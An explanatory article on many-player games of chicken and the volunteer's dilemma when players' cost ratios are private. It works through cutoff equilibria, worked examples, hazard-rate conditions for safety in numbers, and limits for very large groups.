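# Private information about costs and resolve in many-player games of chicken

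## What is many-player chicken, and what can players hide from one another?

Chicken is a game-theory model of a contest in which each side wants the other to back down, and both suffer badly if neither does. In the usual story, two drivers head straight for each other on a narrow road and must each decide whether to swerve. The best outcome for a driver is to hold course while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone and looking like a coward, and last a crash. Any two-player game with payoffs in that order is chicken. Biologists study it under the names hawk–dove and snowdrift, and writers on nuclear strategy have long used it to think about crises between armed states. Swerving is one way to yield, or back down at a cost to oneself, and holding course is one way to press on in the hope that others back down.

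In chicken, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, neither choice is best regardless of what the other player does. A driver should yield if sure that the other will press on, and press on if sure that the other will yield. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria (sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice) in which one driver yields and the other presses on. Each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, and much of the theory for larger groups starts from this case.

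### From two players to many

In n-person chicken, the crash becomes a catastrophe, a loss L that falls on every player if too few yield. Each player prefers that others yield, but would rather yield than bring on the catastrophe. In *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, the biologist Archetti (2009) points out that this game, in which all players share a single outcome, differs from another extension of chicken, in which members of a group meet two at a time.

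The simplest case is the volunteer's dilemma, in which only one player has to yield to avert the catastrophe. The sociologist Diekmann introduced it in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) as a model of social traps, with the diffusion of responsibility among bystanders in mind. In Archetti's version, a group of prisoners face ten years in jail unless at least one of them confesses. Whoever confesses serves one year and the rest go free, so each prisoner wants someone else to confess.

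Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024) note in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* that this game with two players is chicken. The one small difference is that yielding together is no better than yielding alone, because a confessor serves the year whether or not the other player confesses. Koh and colleagues use a variant in which the volunteers split the cost, which restores chicken's strict order of payoffs. Even with the tie, the strategic problem is the same, because a player's best reply is still to press on if the rival yields and to yield if the rival presses on.

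If nobody randomises, the volunteer's dilemma with n players has exactly n equilibria, and in each one a different player yields alone. If that player stopped yielding, the catastrophe would follow, and a second player who yielded too would lose something and gain nothing. Players who could take turns yielding would benefit. Florida scrub jays seem to do this, since in Archetti's account family members alternate as sentinels with little overlap. Without such an arrangement, nothing in the game determines who should yield.

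### The benchmark when nothing is hidden

Suppose the players are identical and all know it, so the game is one of complete information. Yielding costs each player c, which is less than L. The cost ratio t is c/L, which is 0.1 for the prisoners. Because the players are identical, the natural equilibrium to look for is one in which they all press on with the same probability q.

A player who yields loses c for certain. A player who presses on loses L only if the other n − 1 players all press on as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1). If pressing on were the cheaper course, everyone would press on, and then each would rather yield. If yielding were cheaper, everyone would yield, and then each would rather press on. In equilibrium the two expected losses must therefore be equal:

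c = L × q^(n−1), so q = t^(1/(n−1)).

The catastrophe happens when all n players press on, so its probability is

P = q^n = t^(n/(n−1)).

For a cost ratio of 0.3, which Archetti uses as an illustration, the formulas give these values:

| Players (n) | Chance that a given player presses on | Chance of catastrophe (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

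The chance that nobody yields, P, rises with the size of the group, even though there are more people who might yield. This follows from the indifference condition: a player is willing to randomise only if the chance that all the others press on equals t, however many others there are. In a larger group, each player therefore yields less often, by just enough to keep that chance at t. P is t multiplied by the player's own probability of pressing on. As the group grows, that probability rises towards 1, so P rises towards t.

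In experiments, people yield less often as groups grow, but P typically does not rise, according to a summary of the evidence in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). The formula is therefore a benchmark, and it is doubtful as a forecast of how people will behave.

In this benchmark, each player loses c on average, which is what it would have lost by yielding. Diekmann pointed out in the original paper that the players therefore risk catastrophe without gaining anything on average.

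### Why would anyone randomise?

A player who is indifferent between yielding and pressing on has no reason to randomise, let alone to press on with probability exactly t^(1/(n−1)). That probability serves only to keep the other players indifferent. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, calls the equilibrium "weak" for this reason, and shows that it has perverse consequences when costs differ and everyone knows them. With two players, each must press on with a probability equal to the other player's cost ratio, so the player whose cost of yielding is lower is more likely to press on. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders watch someone drowning and only one of them can swim. In the randomising equilibrium, the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

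Diekmann tested this with 328 students at the University of Mannheim, each of whom made one decision. In one version of the game, a rescue was worth 100 points to each member of a pair, but carrying it out would cost one of them 10 points and the other 50. In the randomising equilibrium, the low-cost player presses on half the time and the high-cost player one time in ten. In the experiment, 5% of students in the low-cost role pressed on, compared with 81% in the high-cost role. Most students therefore followed the obvious solution, in which the player with the lower cost carries out the rescue. The pattern was much less clear among five players.

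Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, gave a better justification for randomising equilibria. Suppose that each player has a small private leaning towards one action or the other. Almost every player then has a definite best choice and makes it, so the behaviour looks random only to outsiders. As the leanings shrink, the frequencies of the actions can approach those of the original randomising equilibrium, and in almost all games this holds for every such equilibrium. In a volunteer's dilemma among players who look alike from the outside, those with lower hidden costs yield and those with higher hidden costs press on. Diekmann's benchmark is the limiting case in which the hidden differences are very small. When the differences are large, players need to form beliefs about one another's hidden costs.

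### Types, or how to reason about a rival one cannot see

Private information means that each player knows its own costs but can only guess at its rivals'. For a long time this looked nearly intractable, because player A must also guess what player B believes about A's costs, what B thinks A believes about B's costs, and so on without end.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the regress by adding a move of chance at the start of the game. A lottery gives each player a type, which covers whatever that player privately knows about itself. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's probability distribution F. The players can equally be pictured as random draws from a population with a known mixture of types. Harsanyi's example is two competing firms that do not know each other's production costs or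 financial reserves.

A strategy in such a game is a rule that assigns an action to each type a player might be. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if each type's action maximizes its expected payoff, given F and the other players' strategies. In chicken, an equilibrium strategy can be a simple cutoff, where a player yields if the cost ratio is low enough and presses on otherwise.

The basic model requires the players' beliefs to fit a single common distribution. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit one, but the reduction to a lottery then no longer applies. Simple models of chicken usually assume independent types, so that a player's type carries no information about anyone else's. The general framework allows types to be correlated, and they may often be, because rivals who have read the same evidence about a danger tend to fear it to a similar degree.

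### What a player can hide

A player may conceal its cost of yielding, how large a loss it expects from the catastrophe, how much risk it will tolerate, and whether it is able to yield at all. The first three reduce to a single number, the cost ratio.

A player gets utility W if it presses on and the catastrophe does not happen, Y if it yields and thereby escapes the catastrophe, and X if it suffers the catastrophe. If pressing on carries a risk r of catastrophe, the player's expected utility from pressing on is (1 − r)W + rX, which is greater than Y as long as r is below (W − Y)/(W − X). The numerator is the cost of yielding and the denominator is the loss from catastrophe, so the fraction is the cost ratio, t. A player's cost ratio is therefore the highest risk of catastrophe it will accept to avoid yielding.

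Strategists separately arrived at much the same quantity. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at the RAND Corporation, defined a "critical risk" as the probability of an American nuclear strike at which Soviet planners would be indifferent between striking and waiting, and expressed it as a ratio of differences between payoffs. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run in order to prevail. Like the cost ratio, resolve in this sense rises with the value of winning and the cost of backing down, and falls as the disaster gets worse.

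A player's tolerance for risk affects its utilities. Harsanyi remarks that outsiders may know that a player prefers more money to less without knowing how much risk it would take to get more. A firm that would lose 30 million by yielding and 100 million in a catastrophe has a cost ratio of 0.3 if it weighs losses in proportion to their size. With the same potential losses, a cautious firm whose disutility grows with the square of the loss has a ratio of 0.09, and a bold firm whose disutility grows with the square root has a ratio of about 0.55. Rivals would learn little about these differences from the firms' accounts, which are identical.

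Beliefs about the danger affect the ratio in the same way. Suppose yielding costs 1 and the disaster would cost 10. A player certain that disaster follows when nobody yields has a ratio of 0.1. A player who puts the chance at one in five expects a loss of only 2 and has a ratio of 0.5. At one chance in twenty, the expected loss is 0.5 and the ratio is 2.

That last player will never yield. A player loses at most L by pressing on, even if nobody else yields. If it would lose L or more by yielding, pressing on is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever another player might yield. A player with a ratio of 1 or more is therefore a committed non-yielder, one that presses on whatever it expects the others to do. The probability that a given player is of this kind is z. Strictly speaking, such a player is not playing chicken, since it does not prefer yielding to catastrophe, but its rivals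 may be unable to tell.

The same ratio can represent a player who is unable to yield. Harsanyi argues that, for the purposes of analysis, a strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent to one that would always bring it an extremely low payoff. A driver whose steering has jammed can therefore be treated as having an enormous cost of swerving, and a ratio far above 1. The ratio leaves out scale, so a player with 1 at stake against 10 behaves just like one with 1,000 at stake against 10,000, although the catastrophe hurts the second far more.

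### How many must yield, and can they wait?

How hidden cost ratios affect the odds of catastrophe depends mainly on how many players must yield and whether they move once or can wait.

The required number of yielders, k, is 1 in the volunteer's dilemma. For larger values, *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) sets out the payoffs: everyone suffers the catastrophe if fewer than k players yield, and those who yielded also bear their cost. A player's choice then affects whether the catastrophe happens only if exactly k − 1 of the others yield. When k is 2 or more, players who all expect the others to press on will press on too, because a lone yielder would bear the cost and still suffer the catastrophe. This cannot happen in the volunteer's dilemma, where one yielder is enough to prevent the catastrophe. When k equals n, a single player who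 presses on causes the catastrophe, so free-riding is impossible and the difficulty is whether the players can rely on one another to yield.

Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, separates games in which players observe one another's behaviour from games in which they do not. If players can observe it, each one's strategy is how long to hold out in the hope that someone else gives in. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which waiting is itself costly or dangerous. Knowledge of the other side can then be enough to prevent a crisis. In Powell's account of two nuclear-armed states, the less resolute state backs down at the outset if both know which it is, and a crisis arises only when they are unsure. When players move once and simultaneously, such knowledge does not rule out catastrophe. In Diekmann's benchmark, players know everything about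 each other's costs, and the catastrophe still happens with probability t^(n/(n−1)).

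## How does a player decide when its rivals' costs are hidden?

Suppose each player knows its own cost ratio t but only the distribution F from which the other players' ratios are drawn. All players choose once, simultaneously, and a single yielder is enough to avert the catastrophe. Let the catastrophe cost each player 1, so yielding costs t.

As before, a player that yields loses t for certain. The expected loss from pressing on is now the chance that nobody else yields. If a player has two rivals and thinks each will press on with probability 0.7, the chance that both do so is 0.49. Yielding then has a lower expected loss than pressing on if the player's own cost ratio is 0.4, but a higher one if the ratio is 0.6.

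### The cutoff equation

When the draws are independent, the chance that nobody else yields does not depend on the player's own ratio. A player does better by yielding if its ratio is below that chance and by pressing on if its ratio is above it. This holds whatever rules the rivals follow, even erratic ones, so a best reply is always a cutoff rule. A player whose ratio is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, but this almost never occurs if F is continuous (no single ratio has a positive probability).

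A player yields when its cost is below a cutoff equal to its estimate of the danger. A player who expects stubborn rivals has a higher cutoff, so it yields over a wider range of costs.

In equilibrium these estimates must agree with how the rivals behave. Suppose everyone uses the same cutoff t\*. A given rival presses on if its ratio is above t\*, which happens with probability 1 − F(t\*), and all n − 1 rivals press on with that probability raised to the power n − 1. For t\* to be the best reply when everyone else uses it too, it must satisfy

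t\* = (1 − F(t\*))^(n−1).

*Solving the generalized volunteers' dilemma* (Friehe and Tabbach, 2015) sets out a more general model, in which any number of players may have to act. This equation is the special case in which only one has to.

The equation has exactly one solution. The left side rises continually from 0 to 1 as the cutoff t\* does. The right side starts at 1, because no type lies below a cutoff of 0, and never rises as the cutoff increases and more types yield. At a cutoff of 1, the right side is below 1, provided that some types would ever yield. Since the left side keeps rising and starts below the right side but ends above it, the two cross exactly once.

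The catastrophe happens when all n players have ratios above the cutoff, so P = (1 − F(t\*))^n. The equation lets one replace n − 1 of those factors by t\*, which gives

P = t\* × (1 − F(t\*)).

This is the complete-information formula with the cutoff in place of the common cost ratio.

### Two worked cases

Let cost ratios range evenly from 0 to 1, so that F(t) = t. The equation becomes t\* = (1 − t\*)^(n−1).

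With two players, t\* = 1 − t\*, so t\* = 0.5. Each player yields if its ratio is below 0.5, and P = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

With three players, t\* = (1 − t\*)², which expands to t\*² − 3t\* + 1 = 0. The root between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. Each player presses on with probability 0.62, and P = 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.24. For larger groups, it is easier to find t\* by trial and error. A guess for t\* is too low if it is smaller than (1 − t\*)^(n−1) and too high if it is larger.

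Players would not necessarily find this solution by reacting to one another. Suppose three players start with the cutoff of 0.49 from the opening example. Each presses on with probability 0.51, so the chance that neither of the other two yields is only 0.26. If they all lower their cutoffs to 0.26, that chance rises to 0.55, and further rounds take it to 0.20 and then 0.63. Players who respond in full to the previous round overshoot by more each time, and only gradual adjustment brings them to the equilibrium cutoff of 0.38. Reaching the equilibrium therefore requires either experience or a good deal of reasoning about how the others reason.

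The guarantee of a single solution also depends on the game. If two of three players must yield, a player's choice matters only when exactly one of the others yields. With evenly spread ratios, the probability of this is 2t\*(1 − t\*), and setting it equal to t\* gives two solutions, 0.5 and 0. At 0, nobody yields because nobody expects anyone else to. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) reports something similar in a two-player game in which each player's altruism is private. There can be several symmetric cutoffs when the fear of cooperating alone outweighs the temptation to exploit the other player. In the one-yielder game, yielding always becomes less attractive when a rival is more likely to yield, so expectations of yielding cannot reinforce themselves.

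### What the cutoff costs the players

A player whose ratio t is below the cutoff t\* yields and loses t. A player above the cutoff presses on, and its expected loss is the chance that nobody else yields, which equals t\*. Each player's expected loss is therefore the smaller of t and t\*. In the two-player case this averages 0.375, whereas two players who both have a ratio of 0.5 and know it lose 0.5 each in the randomising equilibrium. With hidden differences, reluctant players gain from having others who might yield, because some of those rivals have low costs and do so, whereas under complete information nobody gained from this on average.

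A larger group lowers the cutoff, because for any given cutoff it is less likely that all the others press on. Expected losses therefore fall or stay the same for every type. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, prove this and add that in very large groups every type does as well as a lone player with the lowest possible cost. These losses include the cost of yielding, so the result does not settle whether the catastrophe becomes rarer.

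The players would still do better with a higher cutoff. Each weighs its cost of yielding against its own loss from the catastrophe and ignores the equal losses that yielding might spare the other n − 1 players. Friehe and Tabbach show that a planner choosing one cutoff for everybody would weigh the cost of yielding against the loss to all n players. In the present notation, the planner's condition is t = n(1 − F(t))^(n−1). For two players with evenly spread ratios, this becomes t = 2(1 − t), so the cutoff rises from one half to two thirds and P falls from 0.25 to 0.11. For three players, the cutoff rises from 0.38 to 0.57 and P falls from 0.24 to 0.08.

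A player could also reach the higher cutoff by asking, before it learns its own cost, which rule it would want everyone to follow. *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas* uses this kind of veil of ignorance to construct ethical rules for players with private costs. However, such a rule is not an equilibrium among self-interested players. With two players and a common cutoff of two thirds, a player with a ratio of 0.6 would rather press on, because the chance that the other will press on is only one in three.

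### How hidden costs come to look like chance

Harsanyi argued that small private differences can stand in for deliberate randomising, and this can be proved briefly for this game. Suppose all cost ratios lie in a narrow range around some value t₀. The cutoff t\* must lie inside the range, because if it were below, nobody would yield and every player would then want to, while if it were above, everybody would yield and every player would then want to press on. The cutoff therefore approaches t₀ as the range shrinks to that point. By the cutoff equation, a given player presses on with probability t\*^(1/(n−1)), which therefore approaches t₀^(1/(n−1)), the probability in the complete-information benchmark.

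A three-player game with an average ratio of 0.5 illustrates the convergence. If the ratios are spread evenly from 0.5 − s to 0.5 + s, the cutoff equation becomes a quadratic, and each player presses on with probability √(s² + s + 0.5) − s.

| Range of cost ratios | Cutoff (t\*) | Chance that a given player presses on | Chance of catastrophe (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.236 |
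| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.276 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.464 | 0.681 | 0.316 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.496 | 0.704 | 0.349 |
| All exactly 0.5 | – | 0.707 | 0.354 |

Players randomise in the last row and follow a cutoff in the row above it, but an observer who could not see their costs would record almost the same frequencies in both, and could not tell the two processes apart from frequencies alone. Watching the same players repeatedly could distinguish them if the players' costs stayed the same, because a player who randomises would switch between yielding and pressing on, while a player who follows a cutoff would not.

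Diekmann found a perverse result in which the player with the lower cost is less likely to yield. Private costs also remove this result if players look alike, because all types then face the same danger.

The table also shows that uncertainty can make players more willing to yield, which Weesie called remarkable. A player yields 29% of the time when all ratios are exactly 0.5 and 38% of the time when they range from 0 to 1. Uncertainty can also make players less willing to yield. With evenly spread ratios and a fixed average, widening the range moves the chance of pressing on towards one half, so players yield more if they would otherwise press on most of the time and less if they would otherwise yield most of the time. For two players with an average ratio of 0.3, the chance of pressing on rises from 0.30 when both ratios are exactly 0.3 to 0.375 when they range from 0 to 0.6.

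#### Lumpy and correlated costs

If costs take only a few values, the cutoff may have to fall among players with the same cost. In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, Healy and Pate (2018) used a game in which the group's success was worth $1 to each member and volunteering cost either $0.20 or $0.60, with equal probability, so the cost ratios are 0.2 and 0.6. With two players, if low-cost players yield and high-cost players press on, the chance that the other player presses on is 0.5. This lies between the two ratios, so neither type wants to change.

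With six players this no longer works. If all low-cost players yielded, the chance that none of the other five yielded would be 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so a player with a ratio of 0.2 would rather press on. In Healy and Pate's solution, low-cost players yield with probability 0.55, which makes the chance that none of the other five yields (1 − 0.55/2)⁵, or about 0.2. Even a slight spread of costs within the low-cost group would remove the need to randomise, because the 55% with the lowest costs could yield and the rest press on.

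Their calculation treats the other players' costs as independent, but costs in the laboratory groups were correlated. Each group had either six equal costs or three low and three high, so a low-cost player knew that at least two of the other five had low costs and that the remaining three were all low-cost or all high-cost. If p is the chance that a low-cost player yields, the average of (1 − p)⁵ and (1 − p)² must equal 0.2. Solving for p shows that correlation alone lowers the prediction from 55% to about 42%.

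When players' ratios are correlated, the best reply may no longer be a simple cutoff. If a player's high ratio suggests that others' ratios are high too, the player is more reluctant to yield but also has more reason to fear that nobody else will. Both sides of its comparison rise together. In the extreme case where all players share the same ratio, each knows everyone's costs by knowing its own, and the game reduces to the complete-information benchmark.

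### When players expect different things of one another

The players need not use the same cutoff. In equilibrium, each player's cutoff must equal the chance that all the others press on, given their cutoffs. For two players with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1, this means t₁ = 1 − t₂ and t₂ = 1 − t₁. These are the same equation, so any two cutoffs that add up to 1 form an equilibrium. At 0.9 and 0.1, one player nearly always yields and the other nearly always presses on, and the chance of catastrophe, P, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At 1 and 0, one player always yields and the catastrophe never happens. The symmetric equilibrium has the highest chance of catastrophe of all these equilibria and the highest combined loss, which averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 when one player always yields.

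With three players, most of these possibilities disappear. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the players' chances of pressing on, the equilibrium conditions are 1 − x₁ = x₂x₃, 1 − x₂ = x₁x₃ and 1 − x₃ = x₁x₂. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives x₂ − x₁ = x₃(x₂ − x₁), so either players 1 and 2 behave alike or player 3 always presses on. If player 3 always presses on, the third condition requires x₁x₂ = 0, so one of the other two must always yield, and the remaining player then always presses on. The game therefore has four equilibria of this kind, one in which all three players behave alike and three in which a single player always yields while the other two press on.

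A designated yielder prevents the catastrophe but may be the wrong player to yield. It must yield even if its ratio is 0.95 and a rival's is 0.05. Friehe and Tabbach make the same point about a planner who assigns the task to fixed individuals. Such an assignment prevents the bad event and avoids duplicated effort, but the costs "may turn out to be quite high". The designated player also has a reason to object.

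Such arrangements are fragile in another way. Let ratios range evenly from 0 to b, where b is slightly above 1, so each player has a small chance of being one who never yields. The conditions become b(1 − x₁) = x₂x₃ and so on, and the same subtraction gives b(x₂ − x₁) = x₃(x₂ − x₁). Since x₃ is a probability and b exceeds 1, they cannot be equal, so x₁ must equal x₂, and only the symmetric equilibrium remains. The same argument works for any number of players. The others can no longer rely fully on the designated yielder, so those with low costs start to yield as insurance. That makes the designated yielder less willing to yield, and so on until all players use the same cutoff. But the result depends on the even spread. If nearly all ratios cluster around one value below 1, unequal cutoffs can remain in equilibrium despite a small chance of meeting a player who never yields.

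Choosing the symmetric equilibrium means assuming that the players cannot be told apart by name, past behaviour, visible differences in size or an agreed order of turns. Friehe and Tabbach defend this assumption by arguing that it is hard to distinguish among people before an emergency. It also suits laboratory games like that of Healy and Pate, who shuffled anonymous players into new groups every round, leaving them little chance to settle on who should volunteer. The assumption is much less plausible where a few players know one another well.

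The symmetric formula overstates the danger in these examples if such players agree on who will yield, but it can badly understate the danger if they disagree. If two players each expect the other to yield, both will press on regardless of their costs, and the catastrophe is certain.

### Where the model came from

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, trace this model to Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma in sociology and to a 1984 economics article by Palfrey and Rosenthal on public goods that a group obtains only if enough members contribute. In that early work, all members had the same, known cost of contributing.

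In *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988), Palfrey and Rosenthal then made the players' motives private. People may be altruistic, but others do not know exactly how much. A person who values helping has a lower net cost of contributing, so hidden altruism has the same effect as a hidden cost. Palfrey and Rosenthal offered this as a more rigorous alternative to psychologists' explanations based on greed, fear and trust. In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (1991), they made the cost itself private. Each of three players had an endowment that the others could not see, and all three received a benefit if at least two gave theirs up. When the players moved simultaneously without communicating, the data strongly supported the equilibrium model.

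Weesie introduced private costs into the volunteer's dilemma and also varied whether players can watch one another. The two conditions together give four models, and in all of them the players are alike before they learn their costs.

| | Players cannot observe one another | Players can observe one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete information** | Each yields at once or never, choosing at random | Each chooses at random how long to wait |
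| **Private information** | Each yields if its cost ratio is below the cutoff | Each waits longer the higher its cost ratio |

Comparing the two models without observation isolates the effect of hidden costs, as in the table of shrinking ranges above, and comparing the two with private information isolates the effect of waiting. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, show that when the game proceeds in rounds, the cutoff remains but rises from one round to the next, so players with higher and higher costs yield as the wait goes on.

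## Does adding players make catastrophe more or less likely?

When all players have the same cost ratio and know it, each added player makes the catastrophe more likely. When the ratios are private, adding players can make it less likely. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who would lose little by yielding, but each player also relies more on the others to yield, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

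### More chances, used less often

Suppose there are two players whose ratios are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each has a cutoff of 0.5, and P is 0.25. If a third player joined and everyone kept the same cutoff, the catastrophe would happen only if all three had ratios above 0.5, so P would drop to 0.125.

But they would not keep the same cutoff. Each player now has two rivals who might yield, rather than one, so a player with a ratio just below 0.5 prefers to press on. The cutoff falls to 0.38, each player presses on with probability 0.62, and P rises back to 0.236. The third player still makes the group safer, but by only about a ninth as much as if the cutoff had stayed at 0.5.

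If the ratios range evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 instead, two players again have a cutoff of 0.5 and P is again 0.25. A third player lowers the cutoff to 0.41 and raises P to 0.27. The cutoff falls by less than in the wider range, but the ratios are packed more closely, so a larger share of types stops yielding.

In both cases the lower cutoff takes away at least some of the benefit of the extra player, and the shape of F determines how much.

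### The condition for safety in numbers

The formula P = t\* × (1 − F(t\*)) separates the two effects. The cutoff t\* is the chance that all of a player's rivals press on, and 1 − F(t\*) is the chance that the player itself presses on. A larger group has a lower t\* and a higher 1 − F(t\*). To find out which change is larger, differentiate P with respect to the cutoff:

dP/dt\* = 1 − F(t\*) − t\* × f(t\*).

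Here f is the density of F, which measures how closely the ratios cluster around a given value. If the derivative is positive, P moves in the same direction as the cutoff, so it falls as the group grows. Dividing by 1 − F(t\*) gives the condition for this:

t\* × f(t\*)/(1 − F(t\*)) < 1.

If the left side is above 1, a larger group raises P.

Statisticians call f/(1 − F) the hazard rate. In the study of lifetimes, it is the death rate at a given age among people who have reached that age. Here it compares the players with ratios just below the cutoff, who will stop yielding if it falls a little, with all the players who already press on. Multiplying the hazard rate by t\* gives the approximate percentage rise in the chance that a given player presses on when the cutoff falls by 1%. If the product is 0.5, that chance rises by about 0.5% and P falls by about 0.5%. If the product is 2, the chance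 rises by about 2% and P rises by about 1%.

For ratios spread evenly up to a highest value b, the hazard rate is 1/(b − t), and the condition simplifies to t\* < b/2. When the range is 0 to 1, the cutoff is exactly 0.5 for two players and lower for any larger group, so P falls from the start. When the range is 0.2 to 0.8, the cutoff drops below b/2 = 0.4 between three and four players, so P rises at first and then falls, and a group needs at least eight players to be safer than a pair.

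The average ratio is 0.5 in every row of this table, and only the players' uncertainty about one another differs.

| Cost ratios | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All publicly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Private, even from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Private, even from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |

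With ten players, the catastrophe is more than three times as likely in the top row as in the bottom one.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* has a related condition. In its model, voters search for a fact and share it with their contacts if they find it. Voters with more contacts search less, but are still better informed if the first bit of effort is the most productive, as with facts that are easy to check. They are worse informed if the fact takes long effort to establish. In both this model and chicken, a larger group does better when its members' smaller contributions still achieve enough. The condition for voters depends on whether a hazard rate rises or falls with effort, whereas the one for chicken depends on the hazard rate's level at the cutoff.

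### How much uncertainty does the reversal need?

Weesie found that the chance of success, which is 1 − P, may increase with group size if players are uncertain enough about one another's costs, in contrast to the models with complete information. The hazard-rate condition makes it possible to calculate how much uncertainty is enough. For ratios spread evenly around an average of 0.5, there are two thresholds:

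- If the range is no wider than 0.33 to 0.67, P rises with every added player, because the cutoff can never fall below half the highest ratio.
- If the range is wider than about 0.10 to 0.90, P falls with every player after the second.

Between these thresholds, P rises and then falls as the number of players grows, but the fall may be slight. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, P peaks at about 0.31 with nine players and then declines towards 0.30, so even a huge group remains more dangerous than a pair. The reversal therefore needs a lot of uncertainty. If players can estimate their rivals' ratios to within a third of the average, adding players still makes catastrophe more likely.

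Uncertainty about other players' ratios can make catastrophe more likely for a pair and less likely for a larger group. The table doesn't show this effect for pairs, where P is 0.25 in every row, because the average ratio there happens to be 0.5. With an average of 0.3, P for a pair is 0.09 if both ratios are public and equal, and 0.14 if they are private and spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. With five players, P is 0.22 with public ratios and 0.13 with private ones.

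When costs are private, success does not always fall as the group grows. The bottom row of the table is a simple case in which it rises. It also rose in an experiment reported by Campos-Mercade (2021) in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, although each individual was less likely to help in a larger group. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* describes the fall in success as fairly robust to changes in the volunteer's dilemma, citing Battaglini and Palfrey among others. That is too strong for games with private costs, and Battaglini and Palfrey conclude only that success may fall.

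Success can also rise with group size without hidden costs. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls rapidly as more people volunteer. Each player still has less incentive to volunteer in a larger group, but the chance that somebody volunteers may increase if the cost is low enough. Higher success rates in larger groups are therefore not enough to show that costs are hidden.

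### When players do not know how many rivals they have

*Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) extends Weesie's model, in which players know the size of the group, to players who know only the probability of each possible size. If larger groups become more likely, the cutoff falls, just as it does when a group of known size grows. If the size becomes less certain but its average stays the same, the cutoff rises and each player yields more often.

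Suppose that ratios are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If everyone knows that there are three players, the cutoff is 0.382. If everyone instead thinks two and four players are equally likely, the cutoff rises to 0.404, because having one rival rather than two raises the chance that nobody else yields by more than having three rather than two lowers it.

This does not make the group safer. If groups of each size are as common as the players believe, P is still t\* × (1 − F(t\*)). In this example, the cutoff and P both rise, with P going from 0.236 to 0.241. Each player yields more often, but not quite enough to offset the fact that half the groups now have only two members who might yield. If all ratios are publicly 0.5, the same uncertainty lowers P from 0.354 to 0.341. Both effects are small, but they have opposite signs, so uncertainty about the number of rivals is not always a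 safeguard.

### What happens in very large groups

As the group grows without limit, P approaches a, the lowest possible cost ratio. The cutoff t\* cannot be below a, because nobody would then yield and every player would want to. It also cannot stay above a by some fixed amount as the group grows. If it did, each player would have at least some fixed chance of yielding, and the chance that all the others pressed on would shrink to zero. But the cutoff equation requires that chance to equal t\*, which would still be above a. The cutoff must therefore approach a. Each player's chance of yielding then approaches zero, so 1 − F(t\*) approaches 1 and P approaches a.

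The average ratio does not affect this result. A huge group with hidden ratios between 0.2 and 0.8 faces the same danger as a huge group whose members all publicly have a ratio of 0.2. Reducing what the typical player loses by yielding would not change the limit, but reducing it for the players who lose least would.

The number of players who yield also stays small. In a very large group where each member has a tiny chance of yielding, the number of yielders follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the average number is m, the chance that nobody yields is e^(−m). Setting this chance equal to a, the lowest ratio, gives m = ln(1/a). When a is 0.2, an average of about 1.6 players yield, whether the group has a thousand members or a million, and one time in five nobody yields.

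If the lowest ratio is 0, P tends slowly to 0 as players are added. With ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1, P is 0.14 with ten players and about 0.03 with a hundred. The average number of yielders rises only from 1.8 to 3.4.

### Better off and in more danger

A larger group may be more likely to suffer the catastrophe, even though Battaglini and Palfrey proved that no type of player expects to be worse off in one. Players with sufficiently high costs expect to be strictly better off.

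Suppose ratios range evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. This range is narrow enough for P to rise with every added player. In a pair, P is 0.25, and each player loses another 0.225 on average through yielding, for a total expected loss of 0.475. In a group of ten, P is 0.38, but the average loss through yielding drops to 0.04. The total falls to 0.42 because yielding less often reduces each player's expected loss by more than the extra risk of catastrophe adds to it.

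The effect of a larger group on a player depends on the player's ratio. A player with a ratio of 0.55 presses on in both groups, and the chance that nobody else yields falls from 0.5 in the pair to 0.42 in the group of ten. A player with a ratio of 0.41 yields and loses 0.41 in both groups. A player with a ratio of 0.45 yields in the pair, so it loses 0.45 and rules out the catastrophe. In the group of ten, it presses on because it prefers a 0.42 risk of catastrophe to a certain loss of 0.45. Players who switch from yielding to pressing on account for the whole rise in P.

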